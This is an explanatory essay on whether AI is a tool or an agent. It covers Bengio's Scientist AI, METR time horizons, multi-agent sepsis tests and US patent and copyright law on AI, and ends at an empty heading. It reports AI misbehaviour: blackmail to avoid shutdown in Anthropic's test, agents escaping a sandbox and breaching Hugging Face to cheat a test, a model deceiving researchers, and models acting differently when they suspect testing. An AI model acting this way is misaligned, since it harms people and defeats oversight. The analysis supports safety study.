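*GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (Barak, 2023) compares a language model to a forklift. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and machine together. In the same way, a person or an AI agent can use the intelligence of a model trained to predict text, without the model being an agent itself. Barak estimated that training for prediction took 99.9 per cent of the computing that went into a system like GPT-3.5, and that a small amount of further training made it a useful chatbot.

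That figure describes the models of 2023. Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes three kinds of trial-and-error training that now follow the prediction stage, including one in which the model learns to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people. The share of computing spent on prediction has probably fallen. That share is also a poor measure of how much a stage of training changes behaviour, since a thousandth of the computing was enough to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Barak did not deny that people would build agents, but concluded that many agents with competing aims could draw on the same predictive model. This makes it less likely that one AI will dominate, though it doesn't necessarily make the world safer.

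Eric Drexler had also separated intelligence from agency in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could surpass people in every field as a collection of services, each with a limited task, with no single system pursuing broad, long-term aims. A town council planning its buses might use one service to forecast passenger numbers, another to write timetables and a third to look for flaws, and none would have a goal that depended on what the council decided. The difficulty is in combining the services. If people pass the work from one service to the next, they cause the delays that Gwern describes. If another AI system coordinates the work for weeks at a time, that system is an agent, although its task could still have limits.

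Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that an AI can complete long projects without behaving like an agent. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) argues that long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that finishes one must keep returning to its target despite them. He says this behavior looks like wanting from the outside, and makes no claim about feelings. He writes that nobody says a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. He adds, with what he admits is less argument, that the target may not be the one the developers intended. In that case, a person trying to switch the system off would be another obstacle to reaching its target.

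Soares's main claim fits the agents of 2026 quite well within a single task. For example, the agents that Chen and colleagues used for safety research kept trying new methods to raise a score. But a system could pursue one goal today and the opposite goal tomorrow because people asked it to, without preferring either. The danger Soares describes requires a goal that lasts from task to task or overrides the operator's instructions. A critical review posted under his essay lists ways to avoid this danger. A system might also "want" to act with integrity, strongly enough to outweigh its other aims. It might be persistent without resisting people. Or developers could keep people involved and not build systems that complete long projects by themselves.

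"Tool-like" is hard to define, which explains part of the disagreement. Whether a system qualifies depends on where one draws its boundary. A computer that calculates a missile's course is a tool, but the missile that contains it steers itself. Similarly, a language model that only predicts text is tool-like, but the same model inside an agent loop is not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree with three parts: the actions open to a system, how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others, and its intelligence. A coding agent that must ask before every command has fewer actions open to it than one that needn't ask, but the two may have the same preferences and intelligence.

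### How the prediction turned out

Four months after ChatGPT's release, West (2023) asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* whether anyone could judge the 2012 debate yet, but gave no verdict. One commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought that Gwern's prediction "seems to be winning out in the end", because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could.

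That provisional conclusion has held up. The first chatbots resembled Karnofsky's tools because they answered questions and left people to act. By 2026, developers were training the leading models to act, and agents at Anthropic were running for far more hours than its employees worked. Chatbots that only answer questions still exist, but they are no longer what people usually picture as the most capable AI.

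Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate proposing an action from carrying it out, though people often choose not to. But he was wrong to expect a tool to score its options and show its calculations. A language model has no list of scored options to display, and its written reasoning is not a reliable substitute. Early chatbots therefore left decisions to people without giving them the clear view of the reasoning that was supposed to make tools safe.

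Some of the pessimists' expectations also look wrong so far. Another commenter on West's post recalled Soares's 2017 account of how hard it would be to get an AI to fill a cauldron with water without flooding the room or going to other extremes. Language models usually handle such requests sensibly because they have learned from human text what people mean by them. This makes agents easier to instruct than many people feared, which is another reason companies use them.

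### Bengio's Scientist AI

If people will keep turning models into agents, one response is to build a different kind of model. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. The design in his 2025 paper with colleagues keeps the intelligence but restricts the other two parts of agency, so the system would have no preferred outcomes and could only state probabilities.

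The design has two components. One generates theories that might explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight proportional to how well it predicts the data, multiplied by a factor that favours simple theories. If two theories fit equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the other's weight (1/2¹⁰). The second component answers by taking a weighted average over all the theories instead of relying on the best one.

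Averaging over theories matters most for safety. Suppose a baker's agent is about to delete a folder of old invoices. One theory, with a weight of 0.8, is that the folder is a spare copy, so deleting it would do no harm. The other, with a weight of 0.2, is that it is the only copy, and deleting it would do harm with a probability of 0.9. A system that used only the more likely theory would put the risk at zero. The average over both is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so a guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent risk of harm would stop the deletion.

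Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. Its most important result so far is a mathematical safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument relies on two departures from how developers train language models.

The first difference is in the data. If a mayor says that free buses pay for themselves, an ordinary language model learns that people write such sentences. The Scientist AI would record that the mayor said it on a certain date, which is true whether or not free buses pay for themselves. It would treat the claim itself as a separate statement and estimate how likely it is to be true. A councillor could then ask whether free buses pay for themselves and get that estimate, rather than the kind of sentence a mayor might write.

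The other departure, which the paper calls consequence invariance, is that training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. A forecast that a bank will fail might start a run on the bank and so come true. If developers rewarded the predictor for being right in such cases, they could teach it to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The paper therefore requires developers to fix the data before training begins and forbids them from choosing between versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used them. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

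The main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. C is the most that training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (both figures are illustrative), the chance would be at most one in a million.

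The theorem is only as reassuring as the arguments that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor could cause the harms they have in mind only by underestimating danger on many questions in a coordinated way. If a disaster needed 30 separate underestimates, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 30 would be 1 in 10³⁰. But errors often have a common cause. A predictor with an inaccurate model of how viruses spread might get all 30 questions wrong, and such predictors would be far more common than 1 in 10³⁰. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pushing towards harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible but still needs testing, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments.

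The system also has to work, and the 2026 paper states what sorting claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished method. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing for training and testing core parts of the Scientist AI at scale. If the system turns out much weaker than ordinary models, Gwern's argument about learning will apply. The 2025 paper partially answers that argument by saying that a system with a good model of the world can generate its own practice data. Programs became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against themselves in this way. But the rules of Go are short and already known, while a model of the world has to be learned from data.

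LawZero's *Research* also describes a study of existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal numbers while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could tell, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also distinguish random noise from dropout, a disturbance that developers sometimes use in training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is being trained, which would make it risky to assume that it will behave the same way afterwards. The finding supports the case for a system with no reason to behave differently in training, though it doesn't show that the Scientist AI works.

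### What would stop someone from making it an agent?

Nothing in the predictor itself would stop a user from putting it in an agent loop by repeatedly asking what a skilled agent would do next and having ordinary software carry out each answer. The 2025 paper describes this risk. Its main technical defence is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would refuse any question or answer whose probability of harm was too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it was checking.

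This could work while a company runs the model on its own servers and controls what users can access. Someone with a copy of the model could remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for security measures, laws and treaties, and the 2026 safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

A guardrail of this kind would allow harmless agents, as LawZero intends. LawZero says its current research directions include agentic extensions. The predictor would only estimate what might happen, while separate code that people could read would pursue the goals and take the actions. The user would still have an agent, but its goals would be written in that code instead of hidden in a model's weights.

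The guardrail could also address part of Gwern's speed argument. In the customer-records example, it could check all 2,000 actions at machine speed and send only the 40 risky ones to a person. The person would then spend 20 minutes on the job instead of almost 17 hours, but would depend on the guardrail for the other 1,960 actions.

### Tools by law, and who would pay

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, wants governments to set the limits. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of the three, such as a program that predicts protein shapes, which is intelligent but narrow, or a self-driving car, which acts by itself but only drives.

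Aguirre proposes that governments track the computing power used for large models and set hard limits on how much anyone may use to train or run one. Governments could enforce these limits because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. More dangerous systems would have to meet stricter safety requirements.

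Limits on computing would also address the risk of people putting a permitted model in an agent loop, because the model would be too weak to be very dangerous. But these limits don't distinguish between tools and agents, and if Barak is right that most of a system's intelligence comes from its predictive model, they would hold back a purely advisory system almost as much as an autonomous one. Liability is more selective because it falls on the developers of autonomous systems, but it works only if a court can identify the responsible party and that party can afford to pay.

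If a single company limited its AI to advice, customers who wanted the work done would go to a competitor. A single country that did the same would risk losing business and military advantage to others. The 2025 paper cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, which suggests how strong the temptation is, and concludes that only global coordination can remove the pressure. Karnofsky considered such a race in 2012 and argued that anyone who released an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore theories of safe AI too. He therefore thought the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

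A rule that applied everywhere would shift the burden from companies to users. A business would pay someone for 17 hours of approvals, and a patient might wait longer for a drug that agents could have found sooner. People saved from an accident by the rule would never know, so they would be unlikely to campaign for it.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero, which researches alternatives, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Taxpayers may contribute later, since the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) says the declaration names LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. Bengio and colleagues hope that a safe system with most of the benefits would make a global agreement easier to reach, because each country would give up less by signing.

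## Which risks does calling AI a tool understate?

People are already running AI agents while researchers work on safer designs, and how these users think about AI affects which risks they prepare for. Calling AI a tool directs attention to the person using it, which works well for some risks and badly for others.

Calling AI a tool works well for describing misuse. If a fraudster has a model write fake invoices from a flour wholesaler, the harmful purpose is his, and fraud law applies just as it would if he had typed them himself. The description also works for accidents caused by careless use, such as when a bookkeeper files a tax return without checking the model's figures. Training and better habits reduce such accidents, as they do with ladders and chainsaws.

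Calling AI a tool understates the risk that an agent will do harm no user asked for. Suppose a baker tells an agent to find cheaper flour. It finds a competitor's password on a public website and logs into his account to see what he pays. The baker didn't ask for this and probably wouldn't have thought to forbid it. Someone who considered only what she wanted and how careful she was would find little to criticise.

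People can also lose control of decisions without any single use of AI going wrong. Suppose every bakery in town lets an agent set its prices because its competitors' agents change prices every few minutes. Each baker has made a sensible choice, but a year later nobody in town decides what bread costs, and a baker who went back to setting prices personally would lose customers. This example applies to a whole town Gwern's point that agents win in the market because they don't wait for people.

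### How much can agents do without supervision?

The evaluator METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than the experts. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score. For GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that the agent always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third, so trying again often doesn't help.

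In early 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she considered that much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise. Only 5 of its 228 took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

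Another difficulty by June was that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve a model's horizon. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

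METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some capabilities was still exponential, but that METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful. Even at designing evaluations, the newest models had gone from clearly below METR's standard to borderline within a year.

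Figures from everyday work are also lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies' models completed in practice. So agents can often finish a clearly specified software task that would take an expert a day or more, but they can do much less of the messier work in most jobs. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent can do damage while failing at a task.

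### A blackmail test in an invented company

The best-known test of whether models cause harm that nobody requested is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which put models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Without being told to, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and leading models from other companies did so at similarly high rates. Some models did it to protect a goal they had been given, and some did it when the only pressure was the threat of replacement.

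No real person received a threat, and the 96 per cent blackmail rate is not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. The researchers had written the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way out. The only two interesting emails were about a shutdown and an affair, so the scenario also resembles a thriller, and a model trained on stories may continue it like one.

Two further results are harder to dismiss. An explicit instruction not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't end it. And when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and under 7 per cent of those where it concluded it was a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results are weaker evidence that it will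 behave well in real use.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to break into practice software inside an isolated system without direct access to the internet. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models had got out of that system and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

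Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous system of agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), traces the behaviour to training runs in May and June, when agents that were meant to work separately found a way to leave one another messages and reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. Their fix happened to wipe the agents' message board. The tests then resumed, and the agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

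The test contained 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up on a problem, and some that were stuck tried increasingly risky methods. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the public version of the test also checked how a model had found it, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the extra effort couldn't raise their scores.

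The agents didn't all behave alike. One wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Others that found the board refused to join in, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical."

OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test, and the safeguards that protect its customers were not running. It later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also concluded that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings come from the company responsible and benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI had tuned its monitoring to look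 for behaviour it now knew about.

METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the models' behaviour, and took no payment. They also report that agents coordinated an attack over several days through an unsanctioned message board. They did not investigate the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's planned remedies.

One reading of the incident is that a tool was badly supervised. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the attack at about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, but argues that so many actions "do not make a rogue AI". He separates what the models did from what the system around them allowed. OpenAI accepts much of the blame for the system, but it also calls the incident a "warning shot" about agents that take dangerous actions "that no human directed". These descriptions are compatible because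 people chose the test, the reduced refusals and the missing monitors, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target.

### A model OpenAI decided not to release

Two months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, citing safety concerns. Gangwar (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

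These were tests, and the reports describe no harm outside the company. They also give no rates, so an outsider can't tell whether the model deceived researchers once in ten tries or once in ten thousand. The decision shows that a company can find such behaviour and give up a release because of it. It also shows that a model can become more useful for unsupervised work even as its deceptive behaviour makes it less suitable for that work.

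### When a team is less safe than one agent

A group of agents can produce a dangerous result even if each stays within its assigned task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The patient records were synthetic. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less.

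Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. No program could catch 27 of them and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. On a budget of $1,000 per patient, even a perfect program could treat only 14 people and would miss half the cases. The agents therefore had to decide how much to prioritize patients over savings.

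In some runs, one agent built the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that used the same model. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases.

| Model | Sepsis: gap between team and single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point |

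More capable models did not consistently make worse teams. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who had tested a model alone, or in a team on one task, could not have predicted how a team would do on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it if they noticed. Across the models, a single agent's program caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. After the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference was about 4 points and no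 longer statistically significant. The explanation fitted the news task less well, and it relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts.

Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Both measures are familiar in hospitals and airlines. The study covers only Claude models, but it shows that the usual advice to test a tool before using it is incomplete, because testing each of the nine agents separately would not have revealed the problem.

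### Decisions that move too fast for people

The response to the Hugging Face breach also shows how people come to hand decisions to faster systems. Hugging Face gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 events, and they reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

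Each of these steps is sensible. At the attack's average rate, agents take about 80 actions in 30 minutes, so waiting for a committee would be foolish. An automatic shutdown is also cautious, because people can restart the work later. But the same reasoning will apply to trading, military defence and the pricing of bread, where a wrong automatic decision may be harder to reverse. People can end up making fewer decisions even if nobody misuses a tool. The evidence for this risk is mostly a trend seen in particular workplaces, and no equivalent of METR's graph shows how many decisions people have given up.

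### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, said in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Forbes Australia, he reasoned that training rewards a model for scoring well, which is only a stand-in for helping people, and that models are learning to manipulate the scoring.

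OpenAI's investigation supports the first part of this. During one training run that contributed to the model behind the breach, attempts to find hidden files or the scoring program became more common, and training reinforced them. The model learned that looking for the answers could earn rewards. In the breach, its agents looked for answers on the servers of a real company, Hugging Face.

To take over, models would still have to seek control over people as well as test scores, keep seeking it from one task to the next, and beat whatever defences people had built by then. The agents in July got in one another's way, wasted days on a check that didn't exist, and left a record that investigators could read. Christiano expects models to improve so quickly that these failures will stop being reassuring. The three-year figure is his judgement, and the incidents of 2026 can't confirm it, but they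 strongly support his starting point.

### Ordinary controls for a normal technology

The best-developed reply to such warnings is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They use "normal" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

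The controls Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind are familiar from other industries. Auditors can examine a system before and during use, engineers can restrict its permissions to what a task requires, and fail-safes can stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because a system must first be shown to work reliably on less important tasks. They also doubt that safety can come mainly from the model, which often lacks the necessary context. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Hugging Face had the same problem when commercial models refused to analyse logs of an attack on it, because their filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

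The breach partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since OpenAI says monitoring and restricted access would have helped. But it is also awkward for them, because OpenAI left its monitors off even though it knew about them and was testing for dangerous hacking ability. The isolation, an ordinary control that OpenAI had tested, failed because the agents found flaws nobody knew about. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that every industry has learned from accidents to use its controls properly, and OpenAI did tighten its rules and pause some training after the breach. Their case is strongest if such accidents stay small enough to recover from.

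In *Unresolved debates about the future of AI* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asks whether it will keep making sense to think of AI as a tool. Her question mainly challenges the predictive part of the "normal technology" view. The recommendation that AI should remain under control is not evidence that it will, so people can accept the recommendation and still doubt the prediction.

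In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and humans soon lose control. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that could do all kinds of human work, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, and that AI should not yet control critical systems. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon strong AGI will come and how quickly the world would adopt it.

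Kapoor's comments a year later fit his earlier position. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks, was not surprised that models did badly on them, and thought a full understanding would need much more work. Slow progress on judgement would give ordinary institutions more time to adapt, but it would help less against agents like those in July, which did their damage with skills that computers can score.

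### Bad supervision or aims of its own?

In principle, an experiment could test whether an agent that behaves harmfully is only a badly supervised tool or has aims of its own. If it is only a tool, the harmful behaviour should depend on the task and stop when that task is finished, withdrawn or changed. If it has its own aims, the behaviour should continue from one task to another, or despite instructions to stop.

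The blackmail test gives some evidence that models can have an aim nobody assigned, because the threat of replacement alone led some of them to attempt blackmail. The models could also have been imitating familiar stories. Researchers would need to test whether models protect themselves in mundane situations unlike those in fiction to distinguish between these explanations.

The breach looks more like agents pursuing an assigned goal, a high test score, by means that nobody wanted. Archer and Suhendra go further and read both incidents as failures of intelligence. But some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Researchers could test whether the score was driving such agents by telling them that their answers had already been accepted and seeing whether they kept collecting passwords. It isn't clear from the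 public reports whether GPT-6.1 Astra's deception served its assigned tasks. The sepsis teams' results can be explained without a hidden aim, since the same model did much better when it was responsible for the whole job.

Most precautions are the same under either explanation. The baker's agent shouldn't be able to use other people's passwords, whether it would do so from confusion or from ambition. The precautions depend more on whether the agent searches for a way through them. Suppose a system has three barriers, and any one attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each. An agent that blunders at random and has to pass all three at once will succeed about once in a million attempts, so 17,600 attempts carry a risk of less than 2 per cent. An agent that keeps its place after passing each barrier needs only about 300 attempts on average. Barriers that are more than enough to prevent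 accidents can therefore be nearly useless against an agent that keeps trying, even if it is only trying to do what someone told it to do.

Calling AI a tool understates the risk that a model has aims of its own, which would make it harder to tell whether a problem had been fixed. A company can repair a badly supervised tool by clarifying its instructions, testing it again and trusting the result. If the model may have something to gain from passing, a good result is weaker evidence, and so is the model's own account of what it did. The company would then need tests that the model can't recognise as tests, and monitors that weren't trained the same way.

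## Who is responsible for what an AI tool does?

A court hearing a claim for damages has to decide who pays, even though researchers may argue for years about whether the harmful agent had aims of its own. Patent and copyright offices face a related question when someone wants to own a valuable result. In the US, both offices treat AI as a tool, so only people can be credited as inventors or authors. Blame is harder to assign because a tool has a maker, a user and often a separate seller, and calling AI a tool doesn't show which of them is responsible.

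### Is the person who spots an invention its inventor?

US patents can name only humans as inventors. The Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains how this applies to AI and compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. AI systems may generate ideas, but "they remain tools used by the human inventor".

The test for inventorship is whether a person conceived the invention, meaning they formed in their own mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research, and the inventor must be able to describe it precisely.

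Suppose a chemist asks a model for drugs that might block a certain enzyme, and it proposes 200 molecules. She notices that one of them should fit the enzyme and avoid a known side effect, so she makes it, tests it on cells and finds that it works.

When she typed her request, she had only a goal, so she hadn't conceived anything yet. After she read the list and picked number 137, she had a specific structure in mind and could describe every atom of it. That is conception on a generous reading, but on a strict one she only recognised an idea that was already complete in the model's output. The guidance allows inventors to use ideas from elsewhere, but it doesn't settle whether recognising a machine's idea counts as conceiving it.

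Her laboratory work may not help much. The USPTO takes its legal test from a 1994 case about the AIDS drug AZT. Government scientists had tested the drug against HIV for the company Burroughs Wellcome. For most of the patents in dispute, the court held that the scientists were not co-inventors, because the company's researchers already had the complete idea and the experiments only confirmed it.

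Earlier guidance, from February 2024, dealt with cases like hers more directly. It applied the courts' test for joint inventors, which requires a significant contribution from the human. Someone who merely recognised the value of an AI's output was not necessarily an inventor, although a successful experiment could sometimes be enough. The USPTO withdrew all of this guidance in November 2025, reasoning that an AI system isn't a person, so the joint-inventor test doesn't apply to one human working with AI. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration, since both versions rest on the same court decisions, and they expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents. The new guidance was still current in March 2026, when Garg and Chagoya Cortés explained it to patent professionals in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions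 (November 2025)*.

If a human colleague had proposed molecule 137, the chemist would probably have had to name that colleague as an inventor. When a model proposes it instead, there is one fewer possible inventor, but the chemist has contributed no more than before. Either she gets sole credit for an idea she would otherwise have shared, or the molecule has no inventor and nobody can patent it. In practice she will probably get the patent, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. But a rival accused of copying the drug could still argue in court that she never conceived the molecule, and the USPTO's guidance doesn't bind the court.

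She would have a stronger claim if she had changed the molecule, for example by replacing a group of atoms that she expected the liver to turn into a poison. The revised structure would then be her own idea, and dated notes would help her prove it.

### Who is the author of a picture or an article?

Copyright protects the expression of an idea but leaves the idea free for others to use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) therefore states that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". People can meet this test if their own work is visible in the output, or if they arrange or alter the output creatively. Writers also keep their rights when they use AI for help. Writer Beware's guide for authors, *Generative AI and Copyrightability* (2025), gives brainstorming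 and refining a plot as examples.

The US Copyright Office concluded that a prompt alone isn't enough to make someone the author of an AI-generated image, even if they revise the prompt many times, because they don't control how the system turns the idea into a picture. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the Office's example, in which it asked an image generator for a cat in a robe reading a newspaper. The system filled in the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, none of which the prompt specified, and added a human hand that didn't belong there.

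The Office also notes that the same prompt gives different results each time. This is the weaker part of its argument, because developers can make a model's output repeatable, and a person who got the same cat every time would still not have chosen its breed. The Office limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025), so a system that gave users finer control might lead to a different answer.

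The chemist can't copyright her molecule, but she can copyright an article about it. If she writes the article and a model corrects the grammar, she owns the copyright. If she pastes in her results and the model writes the article, she has rights only in the parts she rewrote and perhaps in how she arranged the rest. So she could hold the patent on a molecule that a model proposed and have no copyright in the model's description of it. The patent and copyright offices both regard the model as a tool, but a patent depends on whether she ended up with a complete idea in her mind, and copyright depends on whether she controlled the words.

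Both tests check for a human contribution, but the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for copyright in a picture listing his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and he sued. In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled unanimously against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. According to National Law Review's *Human Authorship Required*, the judges reasoned from the Copyright Act as a whole. Copyright lasts for the author's lifetime and passes to heirs, and transferring it takes a signature, none of which makes sense for a machine. The court added that wherever the Act mentions machines, "the context indicates that machines are tools", a passage quoted in AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again*.

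The court also reasoned that machines cannot form intentions, which is close to the disputed question of whether language models have goals. The ruling would stand without that point, because a language model has no heirs even if it can plan, as when it chooses rhymes in advance.

The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), so the ruling stands. It is narrower than the headlines suggested. Thaler had given up the argument that he was himself the author because he built and ran the program, and Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* notes that the judges left this question open. The open question is more important because far more people use AI to make pictures than try to register a machine as an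 author.

### The airline and its chatbot

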